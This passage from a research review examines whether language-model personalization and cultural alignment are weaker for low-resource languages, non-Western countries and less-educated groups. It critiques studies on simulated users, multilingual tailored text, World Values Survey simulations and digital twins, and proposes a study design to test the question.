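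Both studies mostly used questions whose right answer shouldn't depend on the user's group, so they measure unwanted variation, not how much personalization helps. They also give another reason to distrust recognition tests. Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to guess each user's race. GPT-5.2 identified 99.3% of Black users from an explicit note but under 2% from a chat history. OLMo 2 never identified a Black user from dialect, yet its answers differed more by dialect than those of the other two models.

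### Can simulated users stand in for real ones?

A simulated user is a language model that plays the part of a human user in an evaluation. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared simulated users with real people on 18 customer-service tasks, such as changing an order. The agent was always GPT-4o, and everyone wrote in English. About 40 people in each group did four tasks each. The results for people aged 18 to 34 were:

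| Group | Agent's success rate (%) | Simulator's calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2 | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7 | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| US, African American English | 41.0 | 18.9 |

The calibration error is the average difference, in percentage points, between the agent's success rates with simulated users and with real people across six levels of difficulty. The simulator matched speakers of Standard American English most closely. But a rough calculation suggests that even a perfect simulator would show an error of 4 or 5 points on samples this small, so differences of two or three points between groups are weak evidence that the simulator works better for one group than another.

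This study measures task success, not personalization, because it doesn't compare personalized answers with generic ones. The differences between countries were not statistically significant, but the difference between the two American dialects was significant once the sample included older participants. Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American English. The calibration errors were 11.7 and 20.3, respectively.

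Simulated users were also more polite than real ones, using words such as "please" or "thank you" in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% for people. An assistant that misreads indirect complaints might look fine in tests with such users. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues found that simulated users picked a real participant's favourite of four models at most 40.1% of the time, while the participant's own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time.

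A more serious problem with simulated users is that they would hide poor personalization for underrepresented groups. A model that knows little about women in Gondar will play one according to its own assumptions. An assistant built on a similar model will share those assumptions, so it will appear to suit the simulated woman well. This error would be largest for the groups the model knows least about, which are the groups the test is meant to study.

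### A study that would test the hypothesis

A direct test would have real users bring their own requests and judge the answers themselves, without knowing which was which. For each request, the same model would write four answers of similar length:

| Information given to the model | What it is for |
|---|---|
| A neutral note with nothing about the user | Generic baseline |
| The user's demographic profile | Prior-based adaptation |
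| Another person's demographic profile | Separates a good match from the mere presence of a profile |
| The user's answers to a few questions | Elicitation-based adaptation |

Testing a mismatched profile is worth the extra effort. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), a study of donation appeals, messages tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both experiments, while correctly tailored messages beat generic ones in only one.

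Before collecting any ratings, the researchers would measure how well the model knows each group, using the several methods above. They would also have participants judge some pairs of answers again two weeks later, to set a ceiling for each group. Within each kind of personalization, they could then estimate:

gain = a + b × knowledge + c × skill

Knowledge is how much accurate information the model has about the user's group. Skill is how well it answers impersonal requests in the user's language, such as how to fix a puncture. Measuring skill separately keeps clumsy Amharic from being counted as a lack of information about the user. The generic answer's score would be the wrong measure of skill because the gain already subtracts that score, so a low rating that occurred by chance would make the gain look large. The hypothesis predicts that b is positive.

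The sample size needed is a serious obstacle. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) ran a five-day trial in which 992 people talked to a personalized or generic assistant about relationships. They calculated that they needed 380 people per condition for a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. A gain gap is harder to detect because it is the difference between two groups' gains, and each gain is itself a difference between ratings of personalized and generic answers. Detecting a gap of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 760 people for each combination of group and answer type if different people rated the generic and personalized answers. If everyone rated both, and the two ratings correlated at 0.5, 380 people per group would be enough.

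A convincing estimate of b would also need dozens of groups, including some that separate language from culture, such as English speakers in Nigeria and Icelandic speakers in Iceland. Ten thousand participants from five countries would provide only five values of group knowledge, and those countries differ in many other ways.

Repeating the comparison after zero, four and sixteen interactions would help distinguish a wrong initial assumption about the user, which should fade, from a lasting misreading or a missing skill. The generic condition would need the same number of interactions, because Akbulut and colleagues found that repeated use changed people's view of the assistant more than personalization did.

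If b were positive for demographic profiles but close to zero for users' own answers, guessing from demographics would be the problem, and asking users directly would largely solve it. If b were close to zero for both, in a study large enough to detect a meaningful slope, the result would be evidence against the hypothesis.

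## Is personalization worse in languages with less training text?

Comparing languages is a natural first test of the hypothesis because researchers can estimate how much text a model has seen in each. The largest such study found that personalized text was worse in nine other languages than in English. But much of that gap probably comes from models writing less well in those languages, with or without personalization.

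### How uneven is the text?

In August 2026, 49.5% of websites used English, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). Spanish followed with 6.0% and German with 5.9%. Such counts are rough, partly because some sites use several languages. OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026) estimates that 15% of websites are multilingual, with an average of five languages each, so counting one language per site would miss more than a third of all language versions. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* also puts English at nearly half of all web addresses. It adds that languages spoken mainly in poorer countries, including some with hundreds of millions of speakers, have too little text online for their number of speakers.

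Training text is split less evenly among languages than text on the web. Few companies publish the mix, so Takase and Honda (2026) estimated it in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* by having each model write 100,000 passages without a prompt and counting how many were in each language. They compared the results with a sample of Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web.

| Share of text (%) | English | Chinese | Languages outside the web's top ten |
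|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl sample | 43.0 | 4.1 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.3 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Gemma 3 | 74.9 | 3.1 | 7.5 |
| Qwen 3 | 73.4 | 22.8 | 1.0 |

The method ranked languages in roughly the right order for Llama 2, whose makers disclosed the mix of languages in its training data. That doesn't show that the percentages are exact.

The last column covers thousands of languages, and the amount of text varies widely among them. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for the software that splits text into tokens, uses a training mix with 266 times as much Russian as Tamil. The mix was chosen to mimic the imbalance between languages in most real datasets.

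A shortage of text in a language seems to hurt some abilities more than others. Takase and Honda compared models that had seen different amounts of Japanese. Scores on maths and general questions in Japanese rose with the total amount of training in any language, while scores on questions about Japanese culture rose with the amount of training on Japanese text. The trends were loose, and none concerned personalization. If they hold for other languages, an assistant could learn to do maths in Amharic mostly from English text and still know little about what people in Gondar cook.

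### English against nine other languages

*Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities*, by Dominik Macko, tests how well models tailor a text to its readers in ten languages. Sixteen open-weight models, which anyone can download, wrote social-media posts for European conservatives, for city dwellers or for no particular group. Each post was written for Mastodon, Telegram or Twitter/X and argued for or against one of six disinformation narratives. The combinations came to 17,280 posts. Three other language models scored how well the posts suited their group and platform, from 0 for no personalization to 3 for the best.

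The average score was 1.52 in English, 0.99 in German and 0.60 in Estonian. The other seven languages (Croatian, Czech, Hungarian, Polish, Slovak, Slovenian and Ukrainian) fell between 0.67 and 0.78. Every model did best in English, but the size of the gap varied a great deal:

| Model | English | German | Estonian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 2.50 | 2.26 | 1.91 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 2.58 | 2.43 | 1.74 |
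| Qwen3-32B | 2.06 | 1.68 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.65 | 1.40 | 0.88 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 2.31 | 1.67 | 0.32 |
| Average of all 16 | 1.52 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

Anyone who tested only in English would think that Mistral-Nemo personalizes almost as well as Gemma-3-27B. In Estonian it scored a sixth as much.

Gemma 3 is estimated to have the largest share of training text in smaller languages, and its 27B version scored about a quarter lower in Estonian than in English. The scores of Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, from families with much smaller estimated shares, fell by about half. Three families are too few to establish a link between training share and the drop in score, and they differ in many other ways.

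The scores are only loosely related to how much text each language has. Polish has far more text online than Slovak or Croatian, yet all three scored between 0.77 and 0.78. Models may apply what they learn from one Slavic language to another.

Macko reports only the difference in scores between languages, so the study can't show whether personalization adds less in Estonian. General writing ability probably explains much of the gap. The judges found noise, such as redundant material, in about 34% of Estonian texts and 2% of English ones, and about a fifth of the texts meant to be in Estonian were in the wrong language. But the better models rarely made either mistake. Across all ten languages, Qwen3-32B produced noise in about 2% of its texts and used the right language 99% of the time, yet its score still fell by half in Estonian.

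The scores are also uncertain because the judges may be less accurate in Estonian than in English, as Macko acknowledges, and there is no generic baseline to cancel out that error. The judges may also have been too lenient about texts in the wrong language. A small DeepSeek model scored 0.94 in Estonian, twice its score in German, although it wrote in the requested language only about half the time. This may be because it answered some Estonian requests in English and the judges scored it highly for good English.

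The study used the same target groups in every language, so the task didn't require knowledge of how conservatives in Tallinn differ from those in Warsaw. It therefore tests command of a language more than knowledge of its speakers and their values. That knowledge may also depend on how much text the speakers have online. *PerQ* (2025), an earlier study by Macko and Andrew Pulver of texts tailored to social-media platforms, also found the best personalization in English.

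The language of the instructions can matter too. *Cognitive Enhancement* (2026) tested persona prompting with multiple-choice questions in English. Llama3-8B got 52.4% right when the persona description was in English and 24.9% when it was in Khmer, about the same as random guessing among four options. According to the paper, the model's weak Khmer could explain the drop, so the result is weak evidence of how well it understood the persona. Either way, custom instructions in Khmer might make such a model's answers worse than no instructions at all. Llama3-8B is a small model from 2024, and newer models may do much better.

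### Which language should the answer be in?

Bilingual people sometimes ask a question in one language but would find a long explanation easier to read in the other. *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called PULSE to test whether models detect this. PULSE tests personalization because the right response to the same question depends on who asked it.

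Each simulated user in PULSE has a first language and a limited, working or native command of a second. There are six profiles for Korean and English and six for Chinese and English, since either language in a pair can be the first. GPT-5.4-mini wrote ten short conversations for each profile, which show the user's abilities only indirectly, for example through trouble with a joke. The model under test reads one conversation and then gets a new question that mixes the two languages. Its answer passes if it is mainly in the user's first language or, for fully bilingual users, in the main language of the question. Words from the other language are allowed.

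On Korean and English, EXAONE-3.5-7.8B passed 63.7% of the time and Qwen-3.5-9B passed 64.8%. A model that ignored the user and always replied in the question's main language would do no worse. It would pass about 67% of the time, because that language is right for four of the six profiles.

EXAONE did worse for English speakers than for Korean speakers. When users with English as their first language and limited Korean asked an ordinary question mostly in Korean, it gave a suitable answer only 2% of the time. When Korean speakers with limited English asked mostly in English, it did so 19% of the time. This is the opposite of what we would expect if personalization were worse in languages with less training text, but EXAONE comes from the Korean company LG and may have been trained on an unusually large amount of Korean.

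Jang and colleagues also tested a commercial model, GPT-5.6 Terra, and told it the rule for choosing a language. It passed 63.2% of the time when it had to infer the user's abilities from the conversation, and 78.2% when it received the profile directly. Having to infer the user's abilities therefore caused some of the failures, but the model still failed more than a fifth of the time when it was given the profile.

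Training helped more. The researchers first trained the two open models on 27,678 examples of suitable replies, then used reinforcement learning to reward answers in the right language. For users whose conversations weren't in the training data, the pass rate rose to 85.4% for EXAONE and 86.6% for Qwen. Reinforcement learning alone made little difference. Some of the improvement carried over to language pairs the models hadn't trained on. EXAONE reached 75.5% and Qwen 81.1% on Chinese and English, and both passed about 73% of the time on Korean and Chinese, up from about 50%.

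The training also introduced a new error, in which EXAONE answered too often in a user's first language, even when the user was fully bilingual and had written mostly in the other language. In an experiment with a smaller training set, it passed only 38.8% of such cases with new users. Raising the share of fully bilingual users in the training data from one third to two thirds increased the pass rate only to 46.8%.

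The rule for passing is debatable. Jang and colleagues showed 25 Korean-English bilinguals user profiles and questions, each with four possible replies, and asked which replies were suitable. Two of the four always followed the rule, so random choices would have matched it half the time. The bilinguals' choices matched it 70.6% of the time, and only 61.4% for fully bilingual profiles, so a model that always passed would follow the rule more strictly than they did.

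Korean, Chinese and English all have plenty of text, so PULSE can't show whether adaptation is worse in languages with less. Answering in the question's language could matter more in those languages, however. Someone who reads Amharic more easily than English may still write to an assistant in English because its Amharic is poor. If its Amharic later improves, an assistant that copies the question's language will still answer her English questions in English.

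### Recommendations for different kinds of English

A person's variety of English can also affect what a model assumes about them. In *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations*, Venkateswaran, Ang and colleagues (2026) asked six models to recommend restaurants. They used software and ChatGPT to write the requests in Southern American English, Indian English and a mixture of Hindi and English. One Southern American English request used the phrase "worth stoppin' by", while the Indian English version used "worth trying out as such". Each prompt listed 100 Indian and 100 American restaurants, from which the model had to pick 20.

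The models had no user history, so any adjustment to the user had to come from their priors. Llama-3.1-70B picked on average 5.9 more Indian restaurants for the Hindi-English requests than for the American ones, and 3.8 more for the Indian English requests. The 8B version picked 2.5 and 2.1 more, respectively. Mistral Small 3.1 picked 3.1 more for Indian English but showed no significant shift for the Hindi-English mixture. GPT-OSS-120B showed no significant differences for either.

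Venkateswaran and colleagues didn't ask any speakers of Indian English what they wanted to eat, so the study shows that recommendations change but not whether they get worse. Some people would welcome more Indian restaurants, and others would find the guess tiresome. The study also didn't include a neutral version of the requests, so "y'all" may push a model toward American restaurants as much as Hindi pushes it toward Indian ones.

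The same researchers ran a similar test with Walmart products. When the request mixed in Hindi, Llama-3.1-70B recommended more sports, home, clothing and exercise products than for either kind of English. This doesn't match any obvious preference among Hindi speakers. In both tests, the larger Llama adapted strongly on little evidence, which looks more like an overconfident prior than an inability to adapt.

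### What about Amharic, Tamil or Quechua?

A limited search found no tests of personalization in African, South Asian or Indigenous languages apart from these mixed Hindi-English requests, though others may exist. The closest evidence for African languages concerns general ability. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) presents results for several models on seven tasks in 14 African languages. The models did best in Swahili, which has the most resources of the 14, followed by languages such as Zulu and Hausa, and worst in Wolof. They scored about as low in Yoruba, although it has tens of millions of speakers. A personalized answer in Wolof is therefore likely to be worse than one in Swahili, but these scores don't show whether a user's profile would improve the Wolof answer less.

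There is also very little evidence about the strongest models of 2026. The only commercial model from this year in these comparisons is GPT-5.6 Terra, which was tested only in Korean and English, and stronger models have come out since. The models in Macko's study date from 2025 or earlier, so today's assistants probably write much better Estonian.

A newer model wouldn't necessarily close the gap with English. Llama-3.1-70B scored 1.00 in English and 0.24 in Estonian, and its successor, Llama-3.3-70B, scored 1.65 and 0.88. The Estonian score rose from 24% to 53% of the English score, but the difference between the two stayed at about 0.76 points.

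## Is it worse for people outside the West?

Language models tend to reproduce the survey answers of people in rich, well-connected countries better than those of people in poorer ones. Most of the research is about these surveys, not personalization. A model whose survey answers are quite different from those of most Ethiopians might still serve an Ethiopian user well once she explains what she wants.

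### Web text and national values

*Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2024) looked for a direct link between the amount of text online and how well a model reflects a country's values. The study used 94 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about their social, political and moral views. GPT-4o answered each question as a citizen of a given country, in a language of that country, for 21 country-language pairs. An answer counted as an error if it was at least 50% above or below the country's actual average.

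Error rates were more than five times as high for the languages with the least text as for those with the most. A language's share of websites, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 44% of the variation in error rates for GPT-4o and 72% for the older GPT-4-turbo. Errors were among the largest for Ethiopia, where the questions were in Amharic, and for Nigeria, Zimbabwe and Tajikistan.

The 44% describes how closely error rates follow web share across these 21 pairs, not the share of errors caused by a lack of text. Countries whose languages are common online also tend to be richer and politically freer, and either could affect error rates. Kazemi and colleagues note that three of those four countries score poorly on internet freedom, so what people write online there may differ from what they tell an interviewer in private. If so, training on more of that text might not help. With only 21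 pairs, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to about 70%.

The rule for counting errors may have exaggerated the pattern. If a country's average is 2 on a ten-point scale, an answer of 3 counts as an error, but if the average is 8, only an answer of 4 or lower does. The survey asks whether various kinds of behaviour are justifiable, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), so countries with strict moral views have low averages, and even small differences from those averages count as errors. Ethical values were one of three topics on which low-resource languages had clearly more errors.

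The correlation also depends on which languages are included. Kazemi and colleagues excluded Mandarin, partly because the Chinese survey lacked many of the questions. Mandarin had a very high error rate despite plenty of text, so including it would probably have weakened the correlation. The correlation was also weaker without English, Spanish and Portuguese, which several countries share. Hindi and Swahili didn't fit the trend, perhaps because many people in India and Kenya write in English.

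Both models are now old, but later studies have found similar patterns. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Gao and colleagues (2025) had ten models answer a questionnaire on cultural values as an average person from each of 20 countries. The models placed almost every country near the middle of each scale, which made them seem to understand countries that really are near the middle, such as India. To correct for this, the researchers divided each country's distance from the global average by the models' error for that country.

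On this measure the United States scored 1.99 and Germany came next with 1.13. The scores correlated strongly with the share of web content in each country's main language, but also with GDP. The United States is so far ahead on all three that it could account for much of either correlation by itself. Among the other countries, Western ones didn't consistently score higher. Japan (1.03), India (1.02) and the Philippines (0.98) all scored above France (0.96), while Portugal (0.62) came second to last.

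*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) reports a weaker relationship. Predictions were more accurate in countries with more internet access and higher GDP, but depending on the model, internet access accounted for only 8% to 24% of the variation in error and GDP for 11% to 27%. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026), the broadest of these studies, compared simulated and real answers across 59 countries for 2,420 groups defined by traits such as age, education and income. The models were more accurate for wealthier and more technologically advanced countries, and changes that raised average accuracy didn't always make accuracy more equal between countries.

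The countries where predictions are worst also differ between models. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), four models predicted how satisfied individuals were with their lives. Three made their largest errors in Ethiopia, but the fourth, Gemma, did worst in Mexico and best in Iraq.

### Egypt and the United States

National averages can hide how well a model matches individual people. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues, 2024) compared 303 Egyptians with 303 Americans of the same sex, age, social class, education and marital status. The researchers prompted four models to answer 30 World Values Survey questions as each person. An answer that matched the person's own scored 100, and a close answer on an ordered scale earned partial credit.

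The models averaged 59.1 for the Americans and 47.2 for the Egyptians. Both scores are low. On a question with four ordered options, random guessing scores 50 on average if the person chose an option at either end, and 67 if they chose one in the middle. Unordered questions earn no partial credit, which lowers the scores. The researchers dropped questions on which the matched Egyptian and American had agreed. This probably widened the gap, because a model that gives both people the same answer can be right about only one of them.

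Asking in Arabic helped some models and hurt others. GPT-3.5 scored 50.2 for Egyptians in Arabic and 47.1 in English. LLaMA-2, which was trained mostly on English text, scored 44.7 in Arabic and 48.0 in English. Asking in a person's own language may give a model useful information about her culture, but a model with weak Arabic can still score lower than it does in English.

The models also matched people of higher social class and education better than people of lower class and education. AlKhamissi and colleagues averaged this result over both countries, so it doesn't show whether the gap is larger in Egypt. If the gap exists there too, the models would match working-class Egyptians less well than the national figure suggests. All four models are long out of date.

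### Telling the model where the user lives

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing personalization and uses newer models. It tests four models on 101 questions based on the World Values Survey, in 13 combinations of language and country. Of the four kinds of prompt, the first simply asked the question in the local language, the second added that the user was from the country, the third told the model to answer as a person from there, and the fourth asked it to predict such a person's answer.

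They scored the distance between a model's answer and the real distribution of answers from 0 to 1, then measured how much closer each prompt brought the model than its default answer in English. Negative numbers mean it moved further away:

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language only | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| User is from the country | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
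| Answer as a person from there | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| Predict a person's answer | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

GPT-5.4's answers were initially about 0.34 away from people's answers. Mentioning the user's country barely changed that distance, while asking for a prediction reduced it by about a fifth. The model evidently had information about these countries that it didn't use when told only where the user was from.

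It isn't clear that the model should have used the user's country to shape its answers. A user in Amman who asks whether divorce is ever justifiable may not want the majority view in Jordan repeated to her. The study measures how far the model's answers moved toward those given by people in a country, but nobody from those countries judged whether the new answers were better for them.

Asking for a prediction helped most for Jordan with three of the four models, and Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia also ranked high. People's answers in these countries differed visibly from the models' defaults, which left more room to improve, so these gains don't necessarily contradict the hypothesis. The largest improvements were on well-known differences between countries, such as religion and gender roles. Questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult.

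### Countries but not individuals

A language model can predict how countries differ without predicting how people within them differ. Wang (2026) tested both with the European Social Survey in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*. Two small open models simulated survey participants, a method called silicon sampling. They answered 42 questions as 685 real respondents from each of 30 countries, using profiles with up to 20 facts about each person.

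For each question, Wang first checked whether countries with higher real averages also had higher simulated ones. When the model, Qwen 2.5 7B, was given only a person's sex, age and birth year, the median correlation across the 42 questions was −0.03. Adding the name of the country raised it to 0.52. With the full profile, which included education, income, politics and many other details, it was only 0.44.

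Wang then looked within each country to see whether people whose real answers were higher also had higher simulated answers. The median correlation was at most 0.028, close to zero. An ordinary regression using five demographic facts reached 0.210, so the profiles contained information that the models did not use. Even Israel, the country with the best result, averaged only 0.077.

A much simpler method estimated national averages more accurately than the model did. For each country, Wang averaged the real survey results of its neighbours. The typical error was 5.6% of the length of the scale, compared with 18.0% for the model, and the simpler method was more accurate on 41 of the 42 questions. It ranked the countries about as well as the model did when the model was given only the country's name. This method needs real survey data from nearby countries, which may be harder to find outside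 Europe.

The question format caused some of the errors. The model ranked countries backwards on 11 questions, nearly all of which had scales running in the opposite direction to the wording, so that a high number might mean disagreement. Labeling both ends of the scale in words largely fixed this. On the 22 questions Wang retested, these labels also raised the correlation within countries from 0.010 to 0.079, still well below the regression's.

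These results complicate the hypothesis, which assumes that models have useful priors about people who are well represented in the training data but not about others. In Wang's study, the models roughly matched national averages but could barely predict individuals' attitudes in any country. Switzerland had one of the best matches between real and simulated national averages, but the correlation within the country was only 0.014. If a demographic profile barely helps the model predict a Swiss user's attitudes, an Ethiopian user can't be much worse off.

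This argument is limited because Wang tested only small models from 2024, with English prompts, and only on a European survey. Some requests also depend more on what people in a group share than on how they differ. The woman in Gondar follows the same fasting rules as many of her neighbours, so a model that can apply those rules can help her a lot without information about her opinions.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, found a similar problem with larger models and Americans, one of the best-documented populations. Six models each simulated groups of people answering 100 survey questions. A simulated group can get the percentages right on every question and still consist of people whose combinations of answers nobody real would give. Kumagae and Kaneko therefore measured how far each real person was from the most similar simulated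 person:

coverage gap = D₉₅(real to simulated) / D₉₅(real to other real people)

D₉₅ is the distance within which 95% of real people have their nearest match. A gap of 1 means the simulated people resemble the real ones as closely as another sample of real people would, and a larger gap means some real people have no close match among the simulated ones.

On the American part of the World Values Survey, the six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. Drawing each answer at random from the real percentages for that question did better, scoring 1.16, although it ignores how one person's answers relate to each other. A statistical model that also kept the correlations between pairs of questions scored 1.04. The results on an American election survey were similar. Both comparison methods had an advantage because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people they were tested on. Stronger models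 such as GPT-5.4 reduced the gap in some settings, but none did as well as the statistical model.

GPT-5.4 has similar problems in Singapore. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) used it to simulate 2,012 Singaporeans who had taken the World Values Survey. The model reproduced average opinions moderately well, but it understated how much people disagree and distorted how their opinions correlate. Neither study compares countries directly, so neither can show whether the problem is worse outside the West.

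### What people value in their own culture

In *Cultural Authenticity*, van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026) examined how models describe cultures, rather than how they imitate the people in them. They used a survey in which people in nine countries said what they considered most important in their culture, and sorted the replies into categories such as food, architecture, customs and religious rituals. Then they had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku write about each country, 425 times per model, and counted how often each category appeared.

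GPT-4o and Claude matched people's priorities less closely in countries that were culturally more distant from the United States. Gemini showed no clear trend. It matched them best in six of the nine countries, while GPT-4o did best in France, Italy and Mexico. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro also identified the categories in all three models' answers, including its own, and Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the survey replies, which could have favoured Gemini.

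The three models also made nearly identical errors, with correlations of about 0.97. Van Liemt and colleagues see this as a sign of shared bias from training, but their method could produce much of the similarity. On average, architecture and physical spaces made up 45% of the categories people mentioned. The models wrote long answers that mentioned nearly every category, and each category counted once per answer, however much space it got. Any model that covers all the categories about equally will therefore give architecture far too small a share and appear to make the same errors as the others.

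The people and the models also had different tasks. People answered a survey about what mattered most to them, while many of the models' prompts were requests for general information or help with writing. Someone planning a trip to Japan may well want an answer that covers food and festivals as well as temples. The mismatch is evidence about how models describe things by default, but weak evidence that a Japanese user would get poor help.

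### Writing with an American default

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) studied real users instead of simulated ones. The study asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and to write an email asking their boss for leave. About half the participants got suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The model was given the topic and the text so far but no information about the writer, so its suggestions were defaults and weren't personalized.

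The suggestions reduced both groups' time per task by a similar proportion. Indians took 180 seconds with them and 278 without, a reduction of 35%. Americans took 161 seconds with them and 232 without, a reduction of 30%. The difference between the two reductions was not statistically significant.

Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Americans benefited more, because Indians accepted more suggestions to get a similar benefit. They divided each writer's speed in words per second by the number of suggestions accepted, and Americans scored higher. This is weak evidence. The measure uses total speed rather than the improvement from AI, so it favours fast typists, and the Americans were already faster without AI. Accepting more suggestions also automatically lowers the score, although the researchers reduced this problem by excluding essays with more than seven accepted suggestions.

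Indians also edited suggestions in more of their tasks, 63.5% compared with 59.4%, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

The evidence that the suggestions changed Indian writing is stronger. Indian and American essays became more alike with suggestions, and the change was larger when Indians used AI than when Americans did. A simple classifier correctly identified an essay's country 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the emails, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, so the suggestions did more than replace Indian foods and festivals with Western ones.

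Some Indian essays also lost detail when written with AI suggestions. One person writing about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who used AI suggestions, still mentioned lamps and fireworks but filled out the essay with family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth". Essays about biryani written without AI named regional styles and side dishes, while those written with it tended to praise "rich flavors and spices".

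Whether the suggestions changed what people wrote about is less clear. The first food suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. But 3 of the 24 Indian essays written without AI were about Christmas, compared with 5 of the 36 written with it, which is almost the same proportion. Sushi appeared in three Indian essays written with AI and none written without it, too few to support a conclusion.

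The Indian participants may have been easier to serve than most people in India. They did online work in English, and 85% had a degree. In a preliminary check, GPT-4o switched to Indian suggestions once the text gave it an Indian context, so it had at least some of the relevant knowledge. Telling it the writer's country might have improved its first suggestions, but the experiment didn't test this.

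## Who is served worse within one country?

AlKhamissi and colleagues found that models matched the survey answers of better-educated people more closely, and a much larger American study found the same. Both studies tested survey simulation, not personalization.

### Digital copies of real Americans

*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used the Twin-2K-500 panel to build "digital twins" of real people. Each twin was GPT-4.1 prompted with one person's answers to more than 500 questions about demographics, personality, reasoning and spending. The model then had to answer new questions as that person would.

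The researchers ran 19 studies on the panel members and repeated them on the twins. The topics ranged from sharing fake news to hiring by algorithm, and there were 164 outcomes to compare. All 19 were preregistered, meaning that the researchers filed their plans before collecting data. They measured accuracy as follows:

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the twin's answer and the person's) / (range of the scale)

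On a five-point scale, a twin that is always one point off scores 0.75. The researchers also calculated the correlation between twins' and people's answers.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | – |

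Personal data raised accuracy by only 0.014. Nearly all of that came from demographics, and the remaining 0.002 could easily be chance. In earlier research, people in this panel who answered the same questions twice matched their own answers with 0.817 accuracy. If that also holds for the new questions, personal data closed about a sixth of the gap between a generic twin's accuracy and the person's own consistency.

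(The correlation of 0.080 without personal data is probably above zero because many of the studies gave people different versions of a question, and each twin saw the same version as its human.)

Correlation improved more than accuracy because a model can rank people better without getting much closer to their answers. On a question about feeling a lack of control, the full data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

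The profiles may also have contained little relevant information. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning model on the same profiles and up to 650 people's real answers to each new question, but its correlation stayed below 0.29. Richer information helped much more in Park and colleagues' study, perhaps because it was more closely related to the questions the model had to answer.

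Twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. They were also more accurate for political moderates than for people who were very liberal or very conservative. Accuracy was higher for people who attended religious services once or twice a month than for those who went weekly or never. Peng and colleagues show these differences in charts but don't report effect sizes.

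This is a level gap, because the comparison between groups covers only twins with the full data. It doesn't show whether the 500 answers were less helpful for people with less education. But the small average gain puts a rough limit on that difference. If two groups were the same size and the data hurt neither, their gains could differ by at most 0.028. Part of any larger gap between them would have existed before the model received any personal data.

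Peng and colleagues suggest that the training data may represent educated and moderate people better, but there are other possible explanations. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, so people with views close to average were easier to match. The twins also answered knowledge questions almost perfectly and behaved more rationally than people, which would make them resemble people with more education. Groups may also differ in how consistently they answer surveys.

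GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025. Peng and colleagues also tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none did significantly better.

### Do errors grow as groups get smaller?

In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied smaller groups than those defined by education or income. They asked models to estimate what percentage of a group would find an online comment toxic or a chatbot's reply unsafe. This tests how well a model knows a group's average opinion, so it measures the prior rather than personalization.

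Amin and colleagues break the expected squared error of an estimate into three parts:

error = bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

Here k is the number of estimates averaged, V is the variance of a single estimate, and γ is the correlation between the random errors of different estimates. Averaging more estimates shrinks only the last part. A model gives nearly the same number every time, so V is small and most of its error is bias, which asking again can't reduce.

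Bias in turn has two sources. Representation error, r, comes from a distorted picture of who belongs to the group. Processing error, p, arises when the model turns that picture into a number. Together they give:

bias² = (r + p)² = r² + p² + 2rp

If both errors shift the estimate in the same direction, the last term is positive and the total error is larger than the two added separately. If they shift it in opposite directions, they partly cancel.

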